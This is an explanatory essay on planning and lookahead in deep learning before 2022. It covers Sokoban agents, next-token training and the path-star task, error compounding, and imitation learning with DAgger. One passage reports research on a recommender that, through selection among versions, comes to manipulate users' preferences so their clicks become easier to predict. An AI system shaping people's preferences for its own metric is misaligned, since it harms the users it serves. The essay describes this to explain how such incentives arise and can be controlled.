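# Planning and long-horizon reasoning in deep learning before 2022, and the exception of reinforcement learning

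## What does it mean for a neural network to plan?

Planning means working out and comparing possible future courses of action before acting. Programs that do this, such as chess engines, are about as old as artificial intelligence. Deep learning instead trains neural networks, mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, by gradually changing the weights until the outputs score better on some measure. In the decade before 2022, most of these networks learned to name what was in a picture, translate a sentence or continue a text, and critics doubted that anything trained this way could plan. Reinforcement learning looked like the exception. It trains a network on rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them, and by 2019 it had produced strong players of Go, chess and the strategy game StarCraft. Researchers have used the word "planning"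 for quite different things, so how large an exception this was depends on the definition.

### A box in a corner

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, makes the differences easy to see. The player walks around a small warehouse and has to get every box onto a marked target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes or push two at once. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study, used levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. Its agent (the program that picks the moves) received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Each attempt lasted at most 120 steps.

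Suppose the agent pushes a box into a corner that has no target. The push reduces the reward by 0.01, the same as any other step, but the level is now lost because the player would have to stand inside a wall to get the box out. The only real penalty is missing the 10 points the agent could have earned perhaps sixty steps later. Other traps are harder to detect than corners. For example, a box can block the one corridor that leads to the other boxes, and a short list of forbidden moves won't catch every such trap. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method for solving it stays fast as the levels grow.

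Remembering earlier moves is of little use here, because the whole board is visible and the current position contains everything that matters about them. A player with perfect recall could still push the box into the corner. Much pre-2022 work on "long-range" networks concerned memory, and carrying information forward from a thousand steps back is a different task from working out what will happen a thousand steps ahead.

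In Sokoban, an agent that plans would simulate several sequences of pushes before it moves, find that one leaves a box stuck in a corner, and choose another. But an agent can also avoid the corner without simulating anything. If it has lost ten thousand levels by trapping boxes, training may have made that push so improbable that the agent avoids it immediately. This is still foresight, in the sense of acting in a way that takes account of later consequences, whatever computation produces the action. An observer may be unable to tell the two agents apart, since they make the same move.

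### Planning as a mechanism and planning as behaviour

Many definitions say that a system plans if it has a model of its environment, which predicts what each action leads to, and explicitly uses that model to look ahead before it chooses. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero qualifies because it learns a model and uses it to run Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves. Researchers call such systems model-based. However well a model-free agent plays, it can't plan under these definitions because it has no explicit model.

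Guez and colleagues thought this definition too narrow and offered a good counterexample, a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. The definition would exclude the network because of its internal workings, even though it behaves almost exactly like the planner. They proposed judging planning by behaviour instead, and named three properties that a planning agent should show.

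- **It generalises to new situations with relative ease.** Sokoban has far too many layouts for anyone to store an answer for each. A planner can work out the answer for the board in front of it. The researchers tested this on levels that the agent had never met, including levels with more boxes than any in training.
- **It learns from relatively little data.** The rules of chess are short, while a list of how good every chess position is would be astronomically long, so a learner that picks up the rules should need fewer examples. Here the researchers cut the supply of training levels from 900,000 to 10,000 and then to 1,000.
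- **It does better with more time to think.** The researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same while the network went on computing.

These tests differ in strength. A network that has learned good rules of thumb might also do well on new levels, and with a suitable structure it might learn those rules from few examples. Improvement with extra thinking time is stronger evidence, because a fixed reaction gives the same answer however long it waits. But a network that passes information from square to square might improve just because it needs a few steps to take in the whole board. A planner can also fail this test. For example, a chess program that always searches three moves deep gains nothing from more time. The three properties are therefore evidence of planning, and fairly good evidence when they occur together, but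 they don't establish what the network computes. Bush and colleagues raise the same objection to the behavioural evidence, which some other mechanism could have produced.

Their own definition falls between the two. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. It needs no separate model, as long as the prediction happens somewhere. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) object that the 2019 study claimed internal planning without defining it precisely, and they distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents a plan if a simple statistical readout of its internal activity predicts what the agent will do later, and if altering that activity alters the later actions to match.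 Search requires several candidate plans, an evaluation of where each leads, and a choice of the best. A network could therefore represent a plan without having searched for it. Researchers began testing whether Sokoban agents do one or both only years after the agents first played.

Planning in text needs its own definition, because a language model produces words rather than moving objects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines latent planning as having an internal representation that causes a particular later word or concept to appear and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model might represent the word "accountant" in advance and therefore write "an" instead of "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses two similar criteria and calls the alternative improvising. It also reports cases in which a small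 language model planned towards a wrong answer. Planning therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, and a network can also act with foresight out of trained habit, without planning.

### Networks that predict

Most deep learning before 2022 was supervised learning, in which a network receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces an output. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring that output closer to the correct answer supplied with the example, such as the word "cat". The network's output does not affect which example comes next.

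A generative model learns to produce samples, such as images of faces or paragraphs of text, that resemble its training data. Many are autoregressive, meaning they build a sequence one element at a time, with each element conditioned on those before it. In text, the elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Two designs dominated the work on sequences. A recurrent network reads one element at a time and carries an internal summary from each step to the next. A transformer processes a whole stretch of text together, and an operation called attention lets each position draw on the others (in a text generator, only on the earlier ones). According to *ALPINE* (2024), a study of path-finding by transformers, all large language models of its day used this design to predict the next word. *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024) adds that such models have no explicit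 mechanism for devoting computation to text far ahead. That is a fair description of the design, but it leaves open what the weights might learn to do within it.

Both designs can be trained in more than one way. Guez and colleagues, for example, also used supervised learning to train their Sokoban agent, a recurrent network, on an expert's moves. So when a network fails to look ahead, the cause could be its architecture, its training objective, or its data, and we can't tell which from a comparison that changes all three at once.

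### States, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and the reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In Sokoban, a state is an arrangement of the board, the actions are moves in the four directions, and the rule involves no chance.

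A policy is a function from what the agent has observed to a probability for each available action. It can be a network that answers in one pass, or it can contain a lengthy search. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + γ³Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Guez and colleagues set γ to 0.97, so a reward loses half its weight about every 23 steps. The 10 points for finishing a level count for roughly 2.2 when they are 50 steps away.

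An invented position shows the effect of the discount factor γ. Two boxes remain. The agent can immediately push one onto a target for 1 point, but this permanently blocks the other box. Or it can take a longer route that gets the first box onto a target after a delay of 20 steps and the second, with the 10 points for completing the level, after 40. With γ at 0.97 and step costs included, the quick push has a return of about 0.68, assuming the agent then wanders until the 120-step limit, and the longer route has a return of about 3.56. With the same board and rewards, lowering γ to 0.9 changes these returns to 0.90 and 0.19, so the quick push becomes the better choice. Researchers therefore partly determine how far ahead a policy has reason to look when they choose γ.

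The value function gives the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. In practice, a network has to estimate it. The corner push earns the ordinary reward of −0.01, but it lowers the true value of the board because the agent can no longer earn the 10 points. An agent with accurate value estimates could avoid the corner by comparing the estimated values of the boards one push away.

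### The claim as people made it

*The limitations of deep learning* (2017) is a clear, early statement of the doubt that deep networks can plan. In this essay, published on the blog of the Keras software library, the Google researcher and Keras creator François Chollet listed long-term planning, programming and the scientific method among the things "out of reach" for deep networks, however large the training set. He argued that a deep network is a chain of smooth transformations from one space of numbers to another, so it can learn only what such a chain can express, and only where training examples cover the space densely. Adding layers and data would ease this limitation superficially at best. People, he argued, can plan for situations they have never met because they use abstract models of them.

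Chollet's criticism also covered reinforcement learning. He wrote that a network trained with either supervised or reinforcement learning would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. He also argued that a network learning to cross a city on foot would die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars. The trade blog TOPBOTS quotes him making the same point at a conference, where he called both supervised and reinforcement learning algorithms "terrible at planning".

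In the city example, Chollet concedes that the network eventually learns to keep away from cars, which is foresight gained through dense experience. He denied that it could work out the danger beforehand, or cope in a new city without relearning nearly everything. Two of the three behavioural tests, new situations and little data, bear directly on that complaint.

The essay's claim about programming has not held up. Chollet said that a model couldn't learn to write source code from a product description, even with millions of paired examples. Hanna and Ameisen now treat functioning code as an ordinary product of language models. This doesn't show that the models plan their code, but "out of reach" was too strong for at least one item on the list, so the geometric argument can't be trusted to rule out the others.

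The narrower claim, which exempts reinforcement learning, needs a different argument, based on what training rewards. Training on labels or tokens rewards getting the current one right, while reinforcement learning uses a return that includes what happens later. The narrower claim could be right even if Chollet was wrong about what networks can express. It could also be right about foresight but not about planning.

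### Why the line falls at 2022

In 2022 Wei and colleagues, and separately Kojima and colleagues, showed that large language models solve more reasoning problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps first. Whether or not this counts as planning, the model does more computation before it answers, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes these written steps, which anyone can read, from latent planning, which takes place entirely in a model's internal activity. Benchmarks that set language models classical planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a required order, also date from 2022, and there was little systematic measurement before them.

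Language-model training and reinforcement learning have since been combined as well. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that owes its reasoning abilities mainly to reinforcement learning and corrects itself as it reasons in writing. Contrasting language models with reinforcement learning makes less and less sense for such systems. Before 2022 the two were still mostly separate, which makes the contrast easier to test.

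## Why did training on the next label or token give little reason to look ahead?

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as a network's outputs get worse. For an image classifier with N training photographs x₁ to x_N and correct labels y₁ to y_N, the usual loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of photograph i. A photograph adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, and adds more and more as it approaches 0. Each photograph has its own term in the sum, and each term depends on a single output. A Sokoban agent that makes a bad push has to carry on from a worse board, but a classifier that takes the cat in photograph 17 for a fox still receives the same photograph 18. It therefore can't lower its loss by giving a worse answer now for the sake of a better one later.

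Language models minimise almost the same quantity. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the next-token loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With teacher forcing, the model receives the true earlier tokens at every position during training, regardless of what it predicted. A wrong prediction early in a text therefore doesn't affect the later ones, whereas an early push in Sokoban affects the moves that follow. Suppose the text is "She is an accountant" and the model gives "a" a higher probability than "an". Its loss rises at that position, but it still predicts the next word from "She is an". Developers like teacher forcing because it keeps training stable and lets a transformer process all the positions of a text at once.

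Teacher forcing isolates the outputs from each other, but later positions in a transformer still use internal results from earlier ones, so training can shape an early computation to help a later prediction. The next word also often depends on where the text is going. For example, a model that anticipates "accountant" will predict "an" better. The next-token loss therefore rewards some foresight. Whether a model learns to look ahead depends on how large that reward is and whether training can find the computation needed.

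### What the chain rule guarantees

The best defence of next-token prediction comes from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole response into one factor per token. For a prompt q and a response of three tokens,

P(r₁, r₂, r₃ | q) = P(r₁ | q) · P(r₂ | q, r₁) · P(r₃ | q, r₁, r₂)

and longer responses work the same way. A model that gets every factor right will reproduce the whole distribution when it generates one token at a time, however the original text came about. Imagine a huge collection of expert Sokoban solutions written out as text. On one board no expert ever pushes right, because the box would end up stuck thirty moves later. A perfect next-token predictor gives "right" a probability of zero on that board, and the solutions it generates are as good as the experts'. It acts with foresight although each prediction covers only one move.

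This is a valid argument about what a next-token predictor can represent, but it doesn't show that training on a finite number of examples will produce such a predictor. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) centres on this distinction. It notes that critics had mostly attacked generation, where small errors accumulate as the text gets longer. That criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict each token accurately, in which case a separate program could still check its output and backtrack after a mistake. If training never produced an accurate predictor, there is no good plan for such a program to recover. The paper uses a task designed to show that training can fail in this way even when the problem is easy.

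### A graph with one hard choice

The path-star task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node and never meet. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, followed by the start (always the central node) and the goal (the end of one branch). It has to write out the path from start to goal.

In an example graph, five branches of four nodes each lead out from the start, node 12. The goal is node 88, and the correct branch runs 12 → 40 → 7 → 63 → 88. The prompt lists the graph's 20 connections in shuffled order, including 7 → 63 and 12 → 40. A person would probably work backwards from the goal. Only one connection ends in 88, and it comes from 63. Only one ends in 63, and it comes from 7. Only one ends in 7, and it comes from 40. Node 40 connects to the start, so these three lookups reveal the whole path. Following each branch outwards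 until one reaches 88 also works, but takes longer.

With teacher forcing, when the model has to predict node 7, its input already contains the true answer so far, "12, 40". It can find the one connection that begins with 40 and copy the node at the other end. The same method gives 63 from 7, and 88 from 63. Three of the four nodes therefore need only one lookup each, and the model can predict them without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof when its trainer gave involuntary cues. More training data wouldn't remove the shortcut, because it works on every graph.

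The shortcut fails on the first node. Five connections begin with 12, and only the goal determines which is right. To choose node 40, the model has to do all three backward lookups internally before it writes anything. It could have learned those lookups from the later nodes, which together give the path in reverse. But once the model predicts the later nodes by the shortcut, their loss is close to zero and they barely change the weights. Only the first node still provides a training signal, and a network that has learned two of the three lookups predicts that node no better than one that has learned none. If there were ten candidate operations for each lookup, there would be 1,000 combinations and only one would lower the loss. With 18 lookups there would be 10¹⁸ combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue informally for a general version of this exponential growth, but it depends on assumptions.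 For example, a network already biased toward repeating one operation at every step would have far fewer combinations to try.

### Chance accuracy, and near-perfect accuracy in reverse

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs. They trained GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent model, from scratch. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a bigger transformer that OpenAI had already trained on web text. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs and differed only in the node numbers, drawn from 100 possible labels, and in the order of the connections. The models therefore didn't have to handle longer paths or more branches than they had seen in training.

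| Branches | Nodes per branch | Expected from guessing a branch | Correct paths, normal order | Correct paths, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 48.5–49.8% | 98.5–99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 48.7–49.2% | 96.2–99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.1–20.2% | 99.1–100% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 8.1–10.3% | 99.5–99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 0–3.5% | 99.9% (GPT-2 large); 0% (the others) |

With d branches, accuracy stayed close to 1/d, the accuracy of picking a branch at random and following it to the end. On the graphs with 20 branches, accuracy was even lower because the models had difficulty fitting even the training data.

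For the reverse-order column, the models had to write the path from the goal back to the start, so every node, including the first, needed only one lookup. Almost all the failures disappeared. The same networks could therefore represent and learn the lookups, but whether they did depended on the order in which they had to give the answer.

Two further checks support the explanation. When the researchers gave the models a random neighbour of the start as the first node, the models followed that branch at least 99.5% of the time on five-branch graphs, whether or not it led to the goal, as models relying on the shortcut should. The researchers also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, and it was right 18.9% of the time with five branches. So the first node is hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut hurts training by removing the help that the other nodes could have given.

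### Why a low loss can hide a wrong path

In the five-branch case, suppose a model gives each of the start's five neighbours a probability of one fifth and predicts the other three nodes perfectly by the shortcut. Its loss on the first node is −ln(1/5) = ln 5, or about 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Its loss on the other three is about zero, so the average over the four nodes is 1.61/4, or about 0.40 nats. A model that gave all 100 possible labels equal probability would have a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. The first model's loss is more than 90% lower, and with teacher forcing it gets 80% of the nodes right on average, but only one in five of its paths is correct.

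Longer branches reduce the average loss further. With two branches of 19 nodes each, the same strategy has an average loss of (ln 2)/19, or about 0.04 nats, but half the paths are wrong.

The mistake does raise the loss, and a model that looked ahead by working back from the goal would bring the loss down to zero. But the loss is an average over tokens, so the first step, which determines whether the rest of the path is right, gets no more weight than a node that the model can copy. If an agent were instead trained to maximize return, and received a reward only for reaching node 88, a wrong first step would lose it the entire reward.

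Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could also lower the loss by memorising. They trained until they fitted their training graphs perfectly, which means they had memorised the first node of each one. After that, even the first node provided no training signal for learning the general method.

### Is teacher forcing to blame?

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure, reporting chance-level accuracy on path-star graphs of several sizes. The explanation is more open to dispute. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and attributes part of the difficulty to how the task represents the graph. Training on several versions of the same graph with different goals improved results for a variety of models, perhaps because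 only the goal then differs between examples, which makes it harder to ignore. In some settings, a transformer that reads the whole input in both directions also solved the task consistently.

So teacher forcing can make lookahead very hard to learn from data presented in a particular way, but it doesn't make lookahead unlearnable. Bachmann and Nagarajan had no formal proof, didn't test very large models, and considered it unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the same failure. They speculated that fiction might pose a similar problem. A novelist decides on a twist before planting the clues, but a model that reads the clues first can predict the twist from them and may never learn that the twist was decided first. This is plausible, but harder to check than a path through a graph.

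### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried teacherless training, which other researchers had proposed as a way to generate text faster. It replaces the true earlier nodes with meaningless dummy tokens, so the model has to produce the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 large solved 99.0% of the five-branch graphs this way and learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. But it failed completely with 20 branches or with 19 nodes per branch. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the simplest kind of graph, and Mamba succeeded on none. Without the true earlier nodes to rely on, most of the models couldn't even fit the training data.

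Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still sees the true earlier tokens, but extra output layers also have to predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that on graphs with two branches, predicting just one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they supplied. Both models generated one token at a time, so only the training objective could have made the difference.

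The researchers also analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a very small version of the graph. They proved that this small model has weights that solve the task, but that next-token training pushes the first layer away from them. Early in training, the second layer has learned nothing and averages over all positions, so the first layer gets a misleading signal about where to attend. The extra prediction bypasses the second layer. Its target is the goal, which is always at the same place in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend there. The second layer can then learn to find the node before the goal.

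Huang and colleagues then removed the shortcut by using a tree that branches at every step. Next-token training began to work as they added data or enlarged the model, which fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The gains on other puzzles varied. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, which requires true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, but only from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

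Other groups had less success with multi-token prediction on the path-star task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted four tokens failed on graphs with five branches, and only one trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. With the original 200,000 examples, it solved close to 100% of the graphs in all three shapes they tried, the largest with seven branches. No rival method solved all three. Some of those rivals had done better in earlier studies, which used only 50 labels and generated new graphs at every training step. Whether a remedy seems to work can therefore depend on the amount and variety of training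 data.

Another approach leaves the objective almost unchanged and rearranges the data. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later piece of the path into the training text just before the hard choice, between special markers, and mixed these altered examples with ordinary ones. Their models then solved short graphs with up to 20 branches perfectly, even when they generated the path normally, without a marked piece. On a longer graph with two branches, normal generation stayed at about 50%, but accuracy rose to 91% when the model first wrote a later part of the path as a goal for itself. This is strong evidence that the next-token loss can teach lookahead if the relevant information is placed earlier in the text.

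*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more computation instead. Before answering, the model feeds its internal states back into itself for several steps, and training compares each resulting state with a later token of the true answer. On full-size Sudoku, a two-layer model improved from 12.5% to 35.5%. On ProsQA, which asks which of two nodes a starting node leads to, it improved from 80.5% to 91.8%, but on mazes only from 18.5% to 21.5%. Extra layers couldn't account for the gain, since on small Sudokus an ordinary 32-layer model reached 80%, against 93.5% for the two-layer model with lookahead.

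These remedies have so far helped much less with ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, and their best version averaged 59.2% on eight standard tests, compared with 58.8% for next-token training. When Noci and colleagues added lookahead to existing language models, the results on mathematics and logic were mixed and, overall, no better than before. Standard tests may contain few choices like the one at the centre of a path-star graph, or models of this size may already learn whatever lookahead the tests require from next-token prediction. The path-star task shows that next-token training can fail to teach lookahead, but not that it usually does.

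### Models that score a whole output

The path-star failure requires a model that sees part of the correct answer while it predicts the rest. It therefore has little bearing on image classifiers, which give a single answer, or on generative models that produce all parts of an image together. These networks had no training in looking ahead because they made no sequence of choices.

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a simple distribution, so that users can later draw new codes and turn them into new images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator more often classifies its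 images as real. If a face has one brown eye and one blue eye, the discriminator may classify it as fake even though each eye looks realistic, so the generator has to make the parts fit together. This doesn't require foresight, because the generator takes no action in an environment and is scored only on the image, not on any later consequences.

Diffusion models come closer to a sequence of decisions. In training, a program adds random noise to a real image and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, so each step affects the next. In standard training, however, the noisy images come from real ones and never from the network's own earlier steps, much as teacher forcing supplies the true earlier tokens. The network therefore doesn't learn to choose one step for its effect on a later one.

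Diffusion has an advantage in text because the model can revise every position and doesn't have to settle the beginning first. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, list it among five families of methods that depart from next-token prediction. On a path-star graph, such a model could work out the nodes near the goal and use them to choose the first one. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) examines this possibility with several variants of the task. In one, the model has to predict only the node at the junction, so it can't use the later nodes as a scratchpad. Even where diffusion gets the path right, it does so by filling in the answer in a convenient order. The loss still measures only how well the model recovers a given example, not what would happen to someone who followed the path.

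GANs are a partial exception to the rule that outputs don't affect later training. The generator's images become training data for the discriminator, and the updated discriminator then scores the next images differently. But the usual update to the generator treats the discriminator as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the generator's images will affect later training.

### Predictors that change their own inputs

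An ordinary predictor can be in the same position once people use it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, considers a content recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts what users will click. Its recommendations may change what users like or which users stay. The paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. The system can then improve its accuracy either by getting better at predicting its present users, as the developers intended, or by making its users easier to predict.

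If training scores each click separately, it gives no credit for changing users, and the system may behave as though it couldn't make them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive to change users hidden, and warn that a change in the learning algorithm or the training regime could reveal it. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its recommender for a month, each with its own group of users, and keeps the most accurate. One version happens to steer people towards a single kind of video, which makes their clicks easier to guess by the end of the month. The company may well pick that version, even though it trained every version only on individual clicks and nobody asked for influence over users. Repeating this selection many times would favour recommenders that shape their future inputs. Krueger and colleagues therefore argue that designers should control which incentives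 their training procedures reveal, because this can discourage a class of strategies, such as manipulating users' preferences, without anyone having to foresee each one.

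## What went wrong when these models produced long sequences?

During training with teacher forcing, a language model always continues text that somebody else wrote, but when it runs alone, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. For example, if a translation system renders the "bank" of a river as a financial bank, it then has to continue half a sentence about money, and it may go on to write about accounts and loans. Behaviour cloning, the supervised learning of a policy from an expert's recorded actions, has the same problem once the policy controls a car or a robot itself. A network that predicts each single step well can still do badly over a long run, because its mistakes become part of the input to later predictions. The path-star models failed differently, at the first hard choice, before they had made any mistake.

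### One error in a hundred tokens

The simplest estimate assumes that a model makes an error with probability ε at every token. The probability that a text of L tokens contains no error is then (1−ε)^L. With ε = 0.01, about 13% of 200-token texts contain no error. At 1,000 tokens, about one text in 23,000 contains none.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue against large language models. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) defines the error rate as the probability that a token leads out of the set of correct answers. He concludes that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025. The blog post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential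 Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 position paper by LeCun.

The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, the errors are independent, and no error can be corrected later. LeCun doesn't state these assumptions on his slide, but he does draw the correct answers as part of a tree, where a branch that leaves that part never returns to it. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

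Dropping the last assumption changes the result. Suppose a text goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token, as before, but then gets back on track with probability 0.1 at each token. The share of texts that are off track settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%, whether they have 200 tokens or 20,000. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an example. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so its probability of being wrong first rises and then falls.

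A constant error rate is also doubtful. If a 200-token answer contains two risky choices, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are safe, about 98% of the answers will be right. The 2026 post sensibly argues that the algebra is correct, and that the open question is whether it describes the systems people run, especially those that check their output. The algebra probably describes some tasks well, such as Sokoban, where a player can't undo a push into a corner, unlike a writer, who can usually add a correction.

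### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Robotics researchers had already met the problem in a more exact form. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow quadratically with the horizon. Let H be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy π picks a different action from the expert π*, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then

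J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εH²

where J is the expected total cost of following a policy for H steps.

As long as the policy has matched every action of the expert, it is in a situation the expert would also have reached, so the error rates on the expert's situations still apply. Adding them up over H steps gives a probability of at most εH that the policy makes any mistake. After the first mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, where those error rates no longer apply. At worst, the policy then incurs the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most H. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εH × H.

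With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and H = 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is up to 10%, and a mistake can lose up to 100 units of reward, so the expected loss is up to 10 units. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the expected loss would be about 0.1. The loss reaches 10 only if the mistakes come early. A policy that makes a mistake on the first step 10% of the time, and otherwise makes none, has an average error rate of 0.001, and if it cannot recover, its expected loss is the full 10 units. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the steps, the expected loss is about 5, because a late mistake affects fewer steps.

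Supervised sequence prediction can behave in the same way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula for this from earlier work by Kääriäinen. The formula applies, for example, to a model that has to write a row of identical digits, all 0 or all 1, by copying the previous digit, and that miscopies one time in a thousand. If the model always sees the correct previous digit, it averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 digits. When it copies from its own output, it repeats a wrong digit until a second slip flips it back, and the average rises to about 4.7. Learned world models that predict from their own predictions accumulate errors in much the same way.

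*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this problem in a driving game. The policy steers slightly differently from the human driver, and the car leaves the middle of the road. The picture on the screen then differs from most of the training pictures, so the policy is more likely to make another steering error, which takes the car closer to the edge. The policy failed three or four times per lap. It predicted the driver's steering almost as well on recordings it hadn't trained on, so overfitting wasn't the cause. More recordings didn't help, because a good driver hardly ever shows how to get back from the edge.

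### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects those missing examples. Ross and colleagues first train a policy on the expert's own runs. Then they let the policy drive while the expert gives the right action for each situation. The program records these answers but doesn't carry them out, so the car continues wherever the policy takes it. The researchers add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and repeat the cycle. At the end they keep the policy that does best in validation.

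After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a bound of roughly

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεH

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the situations in which the learned policies find themselves, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a road, an expert can steer back within a few steps, so u is small and the loss grows only linearly with H. In Sokoban, even an expert can't free a box from a corner. There u can be as large as the whole remaining task, and the guarantee is no better than before.

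In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with about 1,000 training examples per lap, the DAgger policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Ordinary behaviour cloning didn't improve with more data. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact result of any future action, while the learner was only a set of four linear classifiers, one for each button. With behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its recordings never showed him standing right in front of one. The best DAgger policy did no simulation, but it learned enough from the planner to travel an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

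DAgger helped less in a task closer to text, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. Classifiers that looked at each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Giving them the previous letter, which was always correct during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, so mistakes had less effect on later predictions and DAgger had less to correct.

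### Training text models on their own output

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action wherever the learner ends up. For text, the expert would have to know the best next word after any half-finished sentence, however garbled. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that computing this is generally intractable. They call the underlying problem exposure bias, because during training the model sees only real data and never its own predictions.

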